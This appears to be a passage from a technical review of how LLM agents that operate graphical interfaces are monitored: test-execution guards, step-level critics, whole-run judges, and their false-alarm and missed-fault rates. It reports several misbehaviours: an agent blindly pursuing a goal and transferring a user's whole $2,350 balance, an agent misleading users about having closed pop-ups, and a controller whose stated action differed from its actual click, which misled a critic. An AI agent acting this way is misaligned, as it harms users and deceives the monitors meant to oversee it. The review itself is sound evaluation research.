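ARIA aborted some scenarios without a verdict as a side effect of its retry limits. Salva and Taguelmimt (2025), in *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, deliberately allow tests to end without one. Each test lists its steps in plain English, then the conditions that should hold at the end. One test opens a university's website, clicks "European University" and then "ALL NEWS", and checks that the page has links containing the word "ARTEMIS".

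The system adds two guard checks around each action. Before a click, the readiness check looks for the required element on the page. Afterward, the observation check tests whether the controller completed the action and whether the page changed. If either check fails, the test ends as "inconclusive". Only the final conditions can produce a "pass" or a "fail", so a missed click no longer causes a false alarm about the website. However, if a defect removes the "ALL NEWS" button, the test also ends as "inconclusive", and somebody has to investigate.

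Salva and Taguelmimt call a test unsound if it can reject a correct program, so by soundness they mean no false alarms. Barr and colleagues use the word to mean no missed faults. Because a language model can always make a mistake, Salva and Taguelmimt accept "weak unsoundness", in which false rejections happen only in rare circumstances. They require each agent to be right at least 93.32% of the time, a threshold taken from industrial quality control. Of eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, only Llama 3.1 70B met the threshold for every type of step, and it was right at least 98% of the time on each.

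The threshold is less demanding than it looks because it applies to single steps. If errors are independent, a controller that gets 93.32% of its steps right will finish a ten-step test without error only half the time. At 98%, it will do so 82% of the time.

They also estimate how consistent a test's verdict will be without running it repeatedly. If an agent succeeds at a type of step with probability p, its results have a standard deviation of

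σ = √(p(1 − p)),

and its consistency score is 1 − 2σ. The score is 0 when p is one half and 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails. A test's score is the average over its steps, with a full score for any check that a fixed rule can settle. For Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 14B, the estimate differed from the consistency observed over 20 runs by only 2% on average, but for Mistral Nemo 12B it was off by 30%. A high score says nothing about accuracy, since an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent.

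In a follow-up, *Reliable Execution of Natural Language Test Cases for GUI Applications using LLM Agents*, Salva replaced the language model in the readiness check with fixed rules. A missing button now produces a "fail", while errors, timeouts and steps the system cannot interpret produce "inconclusive". He ran 65 tests 20 times each on six websites he assumed were working correctly. To measure missed faults, he altered 45 tests to describe something untrue of the site, so a reliable system should reject them.

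| Model | Correct site, "fail" | Correct site, "fail" or "inconclusive" | Altered test, "pass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.3% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 24% | 34% | 23.7% |

With the largest model, both kinds of mistake are rarer than in any of the other systems. The task is also much narrower, because a person has already decided what to click and what to look for. Salva wrote the tests himself and made sure each step was clear and possible on only one page of the site.

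The guard checks account for part of the result. Salva compared the system with a version without them, and the guards cut false alarms considerably with every model. They also eliminated missed faults in the 16 tests with an altered action. Without them, the controller would look for another way to carry out an impossible instruction and report success. These tests were easy for the guards, though, because each altered action belonged to a different page, and a rule that looks for the button on the current page is almost bound to reject such an action.

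In the 29 tests with an altered final condition, the guards made no difference. Llama wrongly passed 4 of these tests at least once, and Mistral Nemo 12. Many of the alterations were tiny, such as a change from lower-case to upper-case letters, and a tester might not care about some of them, but the wrong passes still come from a weakness in the design. The system first checks a condition with a fixed rule, and if the rule rejects it, a language model judges it again. The model can therefore turn a correct "fail" into a "pass" but never the reverse. This protects against false alarms from loosely worded conditions, but it also causes missed faults when the wording was exact. Salva suggests treating the rule's verdict as final wherever a rule applies.

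## Judging single steps and finding the one that went wrong

Many monitors look only for controller errors, and their builders assume the program itself works. Papers usually call such a monitor a critic. People can label individual steps as right or wrong, so these studies can count both false alarms and missed faults. Many studies report only accuracy and F1, but a reader can often work out both counts from those figures.

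### Judging an action before it runs

In *Look Before You Leap*, Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for judging each action before it runs. In their example, an agent has to rename a recording to "my_audio" but is about to press the delete button. A monitor that compares the screens afterwards would notice the mistake too late.

GUI-Critic-R1 is a critic model with 7 billion parameters. It receives the task, a text history of earlier actions, the proposed action and the current screenshot, with a red mark where a click would land. It describes the screen, predicts what the action will do and explains whether that would help with the task. It then answers "Correct" or "Incorrect" and suggests what to do. If the answer is "Incorrect", the controller reads the criticism and chooses again.

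Predicting whether an action is correct is difficult. On 656 actions in phone apps, GUI-Critic-R1 agreed with human annotators 69.2% of the time, compared with 66.0% for GPT-4o. But it did worse than GPT-4o on apps that were not in its training data, where it judged 67 of 114 actions correctly (58.8% against 62.3%), and on web pages (63.1% against 68.5%). Training may have taught it more about particular apps than about judging actions in general.

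### Comparing the screens afterwards

*VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) describes a critic that judges a step after seeing its result. In the paper's example, an agent means to press "Order" but hits "Share", and an unexpected pop-up appears.

VisCritic passes both screenshots through the same image encoder, which divides each one into patches and represents every patch i as a list of numbers, fᵢ. It then subtracts one from the other:

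Δᵢ = fᵢ(oₜ₊₁) − fᵢ(oₜ)

mᵢ = ‖Δᵢ‖

Here mᵢ measures how much a patch has changed, and patches that changed more get more weight. The rest of the model combines these differences with the text of the action and the task. It outputs a probability that the action succeeded, a progress score and an error type (no effect, wrong target, page error or timeout). If the probability is below 0.5, the agent can retry or go back.

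Qian compared VisCritic with two simpler critics, one that used text descriptions of the expected change and one that subtracted raw pixels. VisCritic's F1 for recognising successful actions was 84.6%, against 66.2% for the text version and 70.5% for the pixel version. The text version was weakest on small visual changes, such as a highlighted button, and the pixel version when a new page loaded, because almost every pixel changes whether or not it is the right page. VisCritic still has trouble with a counter that goes from 3 to 4, and with adverts and animations unrelated to the action.

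On the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, VisCritic recognised 83.4% of successful actions and wrongly rejected the rest, which is about three false alarms in a run of 20 sound steps. About one in eight of the actions it approved had failed (87.1% precision). The paper doesn't report how many actions failed in total, which is needed to calculate the share of failures that VisCritic missed. The only human labels the main paper describes are for 500 error types, so this test may rely on the same automatic labels as the training data.

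### Does it help to wait?

The fairest comparison of the two approaches comes from Wanyan and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o nearly the same prompt in both positions. The version for use after the action adds the second screenshot and drops the request to predict the result. These are the shares of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks that each combination completed:

| Critic | When it judges | Qwen2.5-VL-72B as controller | GPT-4o as controller |
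|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 22.4% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o | After | 25.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | Before | 22.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | Before | 20.3% | 16.9% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | Before | 27.6% | 29.4% |

As a critic, GPT-4o helped a little when it could see the result of a step and made almost no difference when it had to predict the result. The gap is only about three tasks, but it appears with both controllers. GUI-Critic-R1, a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model trained as a critic, did better than GPT-4o did in either case, so training can make up for not seeing the result.

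Judging beforehand also saved steps more often. Among tasks where the outcome was the same with and without the critic, GPT-4o shortened 26% of runs when it judged before each action and 18% when it judged afterwards. An agent that has already made a mistake needs extra steps to undo it.

Qian reran GUI-Critic-R1 for comparison with VisCritic, pairing each with a Qwen2.5-VL controller. On the web benchmark WebArena, the controller completed 29.4% of tasks with VisCritic and 26.5% with GUI-Critic-R1. On the desktop benchmark OSWorld, GUI-Critic-R1 was slightly ahead, at 17.4% against 17.1%. VisCritic is also nearly twice as large, so these results don't establish whether it is better to wait.

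### Manufactured mistakes

Training a critic requires many examples of wrong actions, but most public collections of GUI runs show people doing tasks correctly. Researchers therefore create examples of wrong actions themselves.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, start from correct steps and alter them by rule, following four error patterns:

- **Failed operations.** The altered action types before clicking the field, repeats a click that already worked, or scrolls when the page is already at its end.
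- **Poor recovery.** The pipeline inserts a screen from a similar run, as if the agent had ended up there by accident, and counts every action except "back" as wrong.
- **Mistimed endings.** The agent stops before the task is complete, or carries on afterwards.
- **Wrong location.** The action is of the right type, but its target is another element on the screen.

This produced about 150,000 wrong actions to go with 160,000 correct ones. GPT-4o then wrote a reason for each verdict, with the error type supplied for the wrong actions.

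Some of these labels are doubtful. A real agent on an unexpected screen might sensibly close a dialog or return to the home screen, but the rule for poor recovery counts both as errors. VisCritic's rules have similar problems. One labels an action as a failure if the screens before and after it are almost identical, though correctly ticking a small box may change very little. Another replaces the second screenshot with one from an unrelated run, which is much easier to detect than most real mistakes.

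Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, have a language model invent the mistakes. It receives a correct action and its context and chooses whichever of 12 error types fits best:

| Error type | Example of the altered action |
|---|---|
| Imprecise click | Lands just outside the button |
| Imagined element | Targets a button that isn't on the screen |
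| Overlooked element | Searches for something already visible |
| Wrong direction or distance | Scrolls up instead of down |
| Mismatched command | Describes one action but outputs another |
| Mistimed ending | Stops early or continues after finishing |
| Skipped prerequisite | Types before selecting the field |
| Misunderstood label | Clicks "Sign Up" instead of "Log In" |
| Ignored condition | Picks an item by the wrong author |
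| Malformed command | Leaves out a quotation mark |
| Inefficient route | Deletes text one character at a time |
| Bad timing | Clicks while the page is loading |

To check the results, three of the researchers looked at 50 pairs of original and altered actions without knowing which was which, and picked the one they thought was correct. Their majority choice matched the label in 72.3% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the mistakes they missed may be hard to see, but other altered actions are probably valid ways to do the task. A second model filters the examples before training, and its choices matched the human majority 76.6% of the time.

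The way wrong actions are produced for training strongly affects a critic's accuracy. To train GUI-Critic-R1, Wanyan and colleagues used wrong actions that a small model had proposed. When they replaced these with random actions, the critic's accuracy on phone apps fell from 69.2% to 50.5%. It had presumably learned to reject absurd actions, whereas a real controller's mistakes are usually plausible.

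### How real errors differ

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the mistakes of 12 agents on OSWorld. Human experts reviewed failed runs, found the step that caused each failure and labelled the type of error. About half of the labels were for low-level problems: selecting the wrong element, clicking inaccurately, taking an action that had no effect or making a typing error. The rest included misunderstanding the task, skipping a necessary step and working on the wrong file or range of cells.

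Agents went on to complete the task in 43% of cases after choosing the wrong element, but in only 13% after working on the wrong file, cells or slide. OS-Oracle has no pattern for the second kind of error. If an agent correctly formats the wrong column, every click has its intended effect, so a critic must compare the action with the task to notice the mistake.

Existing training data consists mostly of errors that are visible immediately, but some real errors surface only several steps later. Bu and colleagues had annotators mark, in 300 failed runs, the earliest step at which someone could identify the mistake. In one run, the agent had to save a report to the desktop, but its terminal command gave only a file name, so the file was saved in the home directory. The screen showed no error, and the mistake was easy to see only for someone who noticed which directory the terminal was in.

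Bu and colleagues also tested whether the difference matters for training. They trained a controller on 100,000 examples, 10,000 of which dealt with noticing mistakes. When those 10,000 came from agents' own errors rather than human slips, the controller noticed 26.6% of the errors in their benchmark, compared with 17.2%, and its success rate on OSWorld rose from 16.1% to 18.8%. This controller was learning to check itself, but a separate critic trained on mistakes unlike those agents make would probably have the same weakness.

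### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

OS-Critic Bench, also from Wu and colleagues, contains 738 actions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed on phones, desktops and websites. Human experts labelled each action and accepted any that moved the task forward, even if it differed from the recorded solution. The best critics agreed with the experts about 68% of the time.

Wu and colleagues report only accuracy and F1, with correct actions as the positive class. But Lee and colleagues later tested their own critic on the same actions and also reported how often it rejected correct ones. Together, these figures imply that about 382 of the actions were correct and 356 were faulty, from which both kinds of mistake follow for every critic:

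| Critic | Accuracy | Faulty actions caught | Correct actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 71% | 35% |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 68.0% | 52% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 61% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.9% | 69% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 48% | 25% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.5% | 31% | 14% |
| Lee and colleagues' critic | 59.3% | 18% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 58.3% | 36% | 21% |

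GPT-5 and OS-Oracle-7B have almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5 catches many more faults and raises twice as many false alarms. F1 is even less informative than accuracy here, because a model that approved every action would score about 68.2%, slightly above GPT-5's 67.9%.

Lee and colleagues present their critic as a cautious filter whose objections are reliable. About 90% of its rejections were right, but its caution about rejecting actions meant that it let through more than four in five of the faulty ones.

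OS-Oracle-7B had an advantage because the test actions come from the same data sources as its training examples. All the general models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. If 5% of actions were faulty instead of nearly half, about one in seven of OS-Oracle-7B's alarms would be right.

The same calculation shows how training on manufactured mistakes affected OS-Oracle-7B. Before training, the model caught 36% of the faulty actions and rejected 21% of the correct ones. After learning to imitate the 310,000 labelled examples, it caught 35% of the faulty actions and rejected 11% of the correct ones. A second stage, which used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts on the same examples, raised those rates to 52% and 17%. Training on manufactured mistakes therefore helped the model detect real ones, but only after the second stage, since imitation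 alone just reduced false alarms.

After reinforcement learning, a model's verdict can also contradict its own written explanation. With an ordinary reward, this happened in about one in ten verdicts. For example, the model would reject an action just after giving reasons to accept it. Wu and colleagues almost eliminated these contradictions by adding a reward for consistency. The verdicts did not become more accurate, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

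Bu and colleagues report much higher agreement. They compared two critics with expert labels on 200 random steps from runs they had generated for training. One critic judges before an action whether it is a reasonable next move, and it agreed with the experts on 88.7% of the steps. The other compares the screens afterwards to judge whether the action did what it was supposed to, and it agreed on 90.6%. Because the critics judge different things, the small difference is only weak evidence about whether it helps to wait until after the action.

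Their F1 scores suggest that roughly half of the steps were faulty, in which case Cohen's kappa is about 0.8. That is good agreement, and enough for filtering training data, which was the purpose. The second critic would be less useful as an alarm. If it is equally accurate on sound and faulty steps, and 5% of steps are faulty, only about a third of its alarms would be right. The researchers also drew the 200 steps from their own pipeline, so the result may not apply to other agents and programs.

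### Checking the click instead of the explanation

Critics miss some faulty actions because they rely on the controller's description of them. Lee and colleagues show a run in which the agent output a description of a click on the "Sales" menu but gave coordinates for the "Catalog" icon next to it. GUI-Critic-R1 approved the click. GERALLT's monitor could make the same mistake.

Lee and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They drew a red cross on the screenshot at the exact coordinates and told the critic to identify what was under it. They also removed the controller's explanation from 30% of the training examples, so that the critic had to learn to use the image. Both changes helped on AndroidLab, a phone benchmark, where the agent completed 51.5% of tasks with the full method, 47.1% when all the explanations were left in, and 46.4% without the cross.

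The critic can still miss finer details. In Windows Paint, it approved a click on "dark red" when the task was to draw a red circle.

### What history adds

A controller may repeat failed attempts if it has no record of them. After each action, Lee and colleagues' critic therefore also compares the screens and updates a short summary of what the agent has achieved so far. The controller reads this summary before choosing its next action.

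They tested the two jobs separately on 154 web tasks:

| Help from the critic | Success with Qwen3-VL-32B | Success with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 30.0% |
| Verdicts on proposed actions | 21.4% | 35.1% |
| Summary of progress | 23.4% | 42.9% |
| Both | 25.3% | 45.5% |

The summary helped more than the verdicts, especially with the stronger controller. But these results are the controller's success rates, so they don't show whether history makes the critic's verdicts more accurate. Much of the benefit may come from giving the controller better notes.

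The critic's notes can be wrong too. In one run, the agent tried to delete an alarm but only closed its detailed view. The critic recorded a successful deletion, although the alarm was still on the screen. Unlike a mistaken verdict on a single action, a mistake in the summary can mislead the controller for the rest of the run.

Once a run is over, a critic can also use what happened after a step to judge it. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide a finished run into groups of steps that share a subgoal, such as opening a file or changing a setting. A model scores the actions in each group together, so it can use later steps to tell whether an earlier one was useful. It then scores how much each group contributed to the task. An action's final score is its own score multiplied by its group's, so it is high only if the action worked and belonged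 to a useful part of the run.

They tested this on CUARewardBench, a set of OSWorld runs by seven agents in which annotators had marked the key good and bad actions. For comparison, they ran other models with two existing prompts. OpenCUA's prompt reflects on a single step, while SE-WSM's analyses the whole run and looks for redundant steps and the first error. The published percentages convert to these counts:

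| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Bad actions caught | Good actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenCUA prompt | 77.7% | 101 of 164 | 14 of 182 |
| GPT-5, SE-WSM prompt | 74.9% | 141 of 164 | 64 of 182 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, OpenCUA prompt | 67.3% | 60 of 164 | 9 of 182 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SE-WSM prompt | 70.8% | 118 of 164 | 55 of 182 |
| Shang and colleagues' method | 81.3% | 116 of 157 | 22 of 180 |

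Changing the prompt greatly changed the kinds of mistakes each model made. With OpenCUA's prompt, GPT-5 missed 63 bad actions and raised 14 false alarms. With SE-WSM's prompt, it missed 23 and raised 64, though its accuracy hardly changed. Anyone who calls a model a lenient or strict judge should therefore say which prompt it was given.

Shang and colleagues' method has the best balance, though its percentages fit a total of 337 actions, not 346. Even if it had failed on all nine missing actions, its accuracy would be 79.2%, still slightly above GPT-5's. It also uses more model calls than the other prompts, so the grouping may not explain all of its advantage. The groups are based on the controller's own statements, so they could be wrong if the controller misdescribes what it is doing.

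### Why critics get steps wrong

The method made 63 errors, and in 41 of them it approved a bad action. Shang and colleagues attribute 41.3% of the errors to a lack of knowledge about the application, 22.2% to misreading the screen, 19.0% to overlooking part of the instructions and 17.5% to overrating the agent's progress.

Reading the screen more accurately would therefore fix fewer than a quarter of the errors. Fixing the largest group requires information about how the program works, which a written test basis could supply at least in part. The critic already had the instructions it overlooked, but turning the task into a checklist before judging might help. These proportions come from only 63 errors from one method on one benchmark and could easily differ elsewhere.

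### Finding the step that caused the failure

Someone repairing an agent needs to know which step caused a failure, and that step often comes well before the first visible sign of trouble, as with the report saved to the wrong directory. Sometimes people could reasonably disagree about which step it was. In another run from Bu and colleagues, an agent had to install an extension from a file. It opened the right panel but didn't notice, and when it tried to open the panel again, it clicked the "File" menu instead. It looked for the installation command there and finally gave up on its plan. The wrong click is the first faulty action, but the agent made it because it had misread the screen. Bu and colleagues therefore allow several labels per failure.

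The prompt in *CUADebug* (2026) lets a model search a long log without looking at every screenshot. The model first receives an index of each step's action type and whether the step produced an execution error. It then requests the screenshots from before and after any step that looks suspicious. The prompt suggests checking steps with an error, steps after a failed step, repeated actions and the last step of a failed run. The model also looks for patterns across steps, such as a repeated mistake that is never corrected, before it submits its finding.

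This saves a lot of reading, but it works better for errors that leave a trace in the log. The command that saved the report in the wrong place ran without an error and did not repeat an earlier command. A model that followed the suggestions would probably begin at the end of that run, find no report on the desktop, and have to work backwards.

Bu and colleagues use other attempts at the same task as extra evidence. Their system runs each task several times and arranges the runs as a tree, in which runs share a branch until their actions differ. A model reads a failed run together with its neighbours in the tree, proposes steps where the run may have gone wrong and writes advice for each. The system then restores the program to its state before a suspected step and lets an agent continue from there with the advice.

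Such a replay can test the diagnosis as well as repair the run. If agents usually succeed when they restart just before a step, and usually fail when they restart just after it, that step probably did the damage. This pattern is better evidence than a model's opinion of the log, but one successful replay proves little because the agent may have been lucky or the advice may have helped with something else. Replaying requires a program that can return to an earlier state, which is easy in a virtual machine and often impossible on a live website.

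When Bu and colleagues added the replays to ordinary attempts as training data, the trained controller's success on OSWorld rose only from 18.1% to 19.5%, but the share of tasks it completed in all four of its attempts rose from 8.6% to 12.1%. These gains show that the recovered runs were useful for training, but they could have been useful even if the model often picked the wrong step.

### Recovering after an alarm

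It pays to catch an error early. In GUI-RobustEval, the benchmark that Bu and colleagues built from their labelled failures, an agent takes over a run that has already gone wrong and tries to finish the task. The takeover happens at different distances from the original error:

| Controller | Notices the error | Success one step later | Success five steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
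| RoTS-32B | 58.8% | 41.8% | 33.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0% | 34.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6% | 44.2% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9% | 16.5% | 11.2% |

Bu and colleagues trained RoTS-32B on recovered runs. Every controller did worse after five steps, partly because there was more to undo and perhaps also because the log contained several steps based on a false assumption. This is a reason to return to the state before the error, where possible, and to remove the failed steps from the controller's history.

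Detecting an error also does little good if the controller can't carry out the correction. GPT-5.1 detected about a third of the errors with or without Jedi-7B, a smaller model that finds the right place to click, but it completed well over twice as many tasks with Jedi-7B.

False alarms can do harm because the controller may abandon a correct action. After a rejection, Wanyan and colleagues tell the controller, "Note that your last decision may be incorrect!" With the untrained 7-billion-parameter critic, such warnings cut GPT-4o's success rate from 23.9% to 16.9%. Wu and colleagues found that using GPT-4o as a critic for UI-TARS-1.5-7B lowered its success rate on both phone and desktop tasks. Using OS-Oracle-7B as the critic raised it, but only from 29.2% to 31.0% on OSWorld.

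A simple calculation shows when a critic is worth having. Let p be the share of proposed actions that are faulty, r the critic's recall and f its false-alarm rate. Let s be the chance that the controller corrects a faulty action after an alarm, and h the chance that a false alarm makes it replace a sound action with a bad one. If all mistakes cost the same, the critic helps when

p × r × s > (1 − p) × f × h.

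A critic that helps a weak controller can harm a strong one, because fewer of the strong controller's actions are faulty. If 5% of actions were faulty, then at the rates from OS-Critic Bench, GPT-5 would help only if a correct alarm were at least about nine times as likely to fix an action as a false alarm is to spoil one. The ratio is about six for OS-Oracle-7B and about two for Lee and colleagues' cautious critic. If half the actions were faulty, all three critics would help even if a correct alarm were only half as likely to fix an action as a false alarm is to spoil one.

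In Lee and colleagues' tests on AndroidLab, the critic GUI-Critic-R1 raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-32B from 44.2% to 49.3% but lowered that of the stronger Gemini 3 Flash from 58.0% to 53.6%. On web tasks, it lowered Gemini's success rate from 30.5% to 22.1%. Lee and colleagues' own critic misses most faulty actions on OS-Critic Bench, but it helped both models, probably because it rarely interrupted a correct action.

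Some of a critic's mistakes do more harm than others. Retrying a harmless click wastes a few seconds, but if the critic wrongly reports that "Send" failed, a retry sends the message twice. It makes sense to accept more false alarms before an irreversible action. After such an action, the critic should have much better evidence of failure before it tells the controller to try again.

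## Agreement with people on whole runs

Scoring an agent, or choosing which of its runs to train on, requires a verdict on each finished run. Papers usually call the monitor that gives this verdict a judge. To test a judge, researchers ask people to label recorded runs and then count how often the judge's verdicts match the labels.

### What a match can establish

People usually label runs from the same kind of record that the judge reads, so a match shows that the judge interprets the record much as they do, but not that the record contains everything that matters. For example, both the judge and the human would miss the "Save" button that writes nothing to disk, and their matching labels would count as agreement.

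*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having its judge decide only whether the screenshots from a web task support the agent's answer, without reopening the website. A person can also decide this from the record. But a correct answer can fail under this standard if the agent already knew it and never looked it up.

Hints can also raise agreement, because confirming a fault that somebody has already described is easier than noticing one that nobody expected. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied agents that pursue a goal when they should stop. For each task, they wrote an explanation of what misbehaviour to look for. The judge read these explanations, and so did the annotators, who were three of the paper's authors.

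The labels depend on who does the labelling. For *iOSWorld*, four people each graded a different share of the runs, so their agreement with one another can't be measured. The judge's kappa was 0.64 against one annotator and 0.92 against another. That range is as wide as the range across the six models the researchers tried as judges, though some of it is probably chance because each person graded at most 47 runs.

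### One step at a time or the whole run

The tasks in *iOSWorld* take place in simulated iPhone apps and have about eight criteria each on average. The researchers had GPT-5.4 Mini check 1,094 criteria across 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 in two ways. In the whole-run version, it received all of a run's screenshots and actions in one request. In the per-step version, it received each step in a separate request, and a criterion counted as met if GPT-5.4 Mini found it met at any step.

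People considered 67% of the criteria met. Together with the published accuracy, this gives both kinds of mistake:

| How the judge read the run | Unmet criteria passed (of about 361) | Met criteria failed (of about 733) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 79 (22%) | 69 (9%) | 0.69 |
| One step at a time | 188 (52%) | About 20 (3%) | 0.51 |

The per-step judge missed about half of the unmet criteria, but it also raised far fewer false alarms. The "any step" rule could produce this pattern by itself, because every step is another chance to pass a criterion by mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly passes an unmet criterion on 2% of steps, independently each time. Opus took about 34 steps per task, and over 34 steps the chance of at least one wrong pass is

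1 − 0.98³⁴ ≈ 50%.

The rule also counts actions that the agent later undoes. If the agent books a table at step 10 and cancels it at step 20, the booking still counts.

The comparison is slightly imperfect because, according to the printed prompts, only the per-step judge reads the controller's reasoning. Some of that judge's leniency may come from relying on what the controller wrote, as happened with the judge in Lù and colleagues' example of the wrong product.

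A judge can also give a verdict on every step after reading the whole run. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a single request that may contain hundreds of screenshots. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests that large. Each of the 305 desktop tasks consists of about nine subgoals that the agent must complete in order. For each step, the judge decides which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal.

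The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". The human column compares two people who labelled the runs independently.

| Question about the step | GPT-5.6-Sol, maximum reasoning | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Completed? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge recognises finished subgoals nearly as well as a person does, but it is much worse at recognising subgoals that can't be finished, for example because the menu option mentioned in the task doesn't exist. People marked 15.3% of steps as infeasible and the judge marked 5.1%, so it missed at least two-thirds of the steps that people marked. If the published shares and F1 describe the same steps, the judge caught about one in five infeasible steps and wrongly marked about 2% of feasible steps as infeasible.

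This weakness matters in software testing because judging whether a task is feasible is much like deciding whether the software or the agent caused a failure. If the agent can't find an option, the software may have a defect, or the agent may have looked in the wrong submenu. Two people agreed on feasibility with a kappa of 0.85, though Wang and colleagues suggest that the question is partly subjective. Going from no reasoning to the maximum raised the judge's completion score from 67.8 to 94.3 but lowered its feasibility score from 67.5 to 61.9, as it became less likely to call a task impossible.

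### Raw screenshots or extracted evidence

Long runs contain more images than many models can examine closely, so Nam and colleagues split the judging into three stages. First, a model records the text on each screenshot, along with relevant icons, badges and pictures. Next, the judge matches this evidence to the claims in the agent's answer and to a list of facts that the agent should have checked. Finally, it decides whether the evidence supports them.

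It then gives the run one of four labels: the agent failed the task, answered without seeing the necessary evidence, saw the evidence but claimed more than it showed, or succeeded with full support. In one run, an agent had to find a data analytics course on Coursera for someone with no technical background. It waited on the home page for two steps and then recommended a Google certificate as suitable for beginners, without opening the course page. The recommendation may be good, but the agent had checked only that the course existed.

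The researchers compared four kinds of input, using the same judge model (Qwen3-VL-235B) and the same runs. The table shows how often the judge chose the same label as people:

| What the judge received | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted evidence | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, at reduced size | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight screenshots at a time, with earlier text | 70% | 58% | 58% |
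| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

Extraction helped even in the shortest runs, so the number of images doesn't fully explain the benefit. Writing the evidence down probably also keeps the judge from relying on evidence it hasn't found in the images. GUIJudge likewise did much worse without its step of finding the relevant screens before judging them.

Agreement on four labels doesn't separate false alarms from missed faults, but a second check measured false alarms for one label. Three people reviewed all 27 of one agent's runs that the judge had labelled as answered without the necessary evidence. All three agreed with the label in 25 cases, a precision of 93% (95% interval roughly 77% to 98%). Nobody made the same check on runs with other labels, so the number of missed faults is unknown.

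Nam and colleagues describe a false alarm and a missed fault. In the first case, an agent recommended a piece of furniture for its round top and slim legs, which were visible in the product photo. The extraction stage left out these details, so the later stages could not confirm the claim, and the judge wrongly flagged it. In the second, the agent claimed that photos of a recreation area showed a child playing in the sand. The judge accepted the claim, but a human annotator did not find this in the photos.

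Most disagreements were about evidence of this kind. The judge and the annotators differed on about 1 of 126 runs when the question was whether the agent had completed the task, and on about 9 when the answer also had to be fully supported.

### Text, images or the state of the program

Showing a model judge images does not always bring its verdicts closer to people's. In *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), members of the public submitted web tasks and chose the better of two agents' runs, or declared a tie. GPT-4o then judged the same pairs. It agreed with the original voter 79% of the time when it read only the text of the runs, 68% when it also received animated screenshots, and 48% when it received only the screenshots.

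The study used only 25 pairs, and several of its percentages fit only a total of 19 (63.2% is 12 out of 19), so the drop from 79% to 68% amounts to two or three pairs. GPT-4o is also an old model. Because the judges compared runs instead of passing or failing them, these figures can't show how often they raised false alarms or missed faults.

The human judgments were also inconsistent. When Anupam and colleagues asked new people to judge the same pairs, any two of them agreed only 57.6% of the time, or 83% when ties were excluded. The original voters may also have relied mainly on what the agents wrote. They ranked DeepSeek-R1 first, although it was the only agent that could not see the screen, and further tests showed that it regularly misled users about having closed pop-up banners. If voters believed what an agent wrote, a judge that read only the text would agree with them more often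 without being more accurate.

Shayegani and colleagues provide better evidence on what a judge needs, though from only 48 runs by GPT-4.1. In all three settings they compared, the judges read the controller's reasoning and actions for every step. One setting added a caption of each screenshot, and another added the accessibility tree. No setting in this comparison included the screenshots themselves.

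The judges answered two questions. The first was whether the agent had blindly pursued its goal, and the second was whether it had actually carried out the undesired action. In one run, the user's request to transfer money left the amount and the account unclear, and the agent sent the entire balance of $2,350. "Yes" means a fault here, so the published precision and recall convert directly:

| Judge and input | Blind pursuit: missed (of 30) | Blind pursuit: false alarms (of 18) | Carried out: missed (of 19) | Carried out: false alarms (of 29) |
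|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reasoning and actions | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1, with captions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1, with tree | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| o4-mini, reasoning and actions | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| o4-mini, with captions | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| o4-mini, with tree | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

For o4-mini, the tree made no difference on the first question, presumably because an agent's reasoning already shows what it was trying to do. The tree helped on the second, because whether a transfer went through depends on the program, not on the agent's account. Without the tree, both judges quite often believed that an agent had done something when it had only tried. The differences are only a few runs each, but they are in the same direction for both models.

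A judge may need little more than text to assess what the agent intended, but it needs some record of the program's state to assess what happened. Captions fall between text and such a record, perhaps because their writer has to guess which details will matter.

### Strict and lenient judges

The researchers behind *iOSWorld* had six models judge the same 128 runs. The paper gives the number of mistakes for two of the models. For the others, the numbers follow from the kappa and the share of runs passed, and may be off by one:

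| Judge | Failed runs passed (of 76) | Successful runs failed (of 52) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 10 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6 | 8 | 0.77 |
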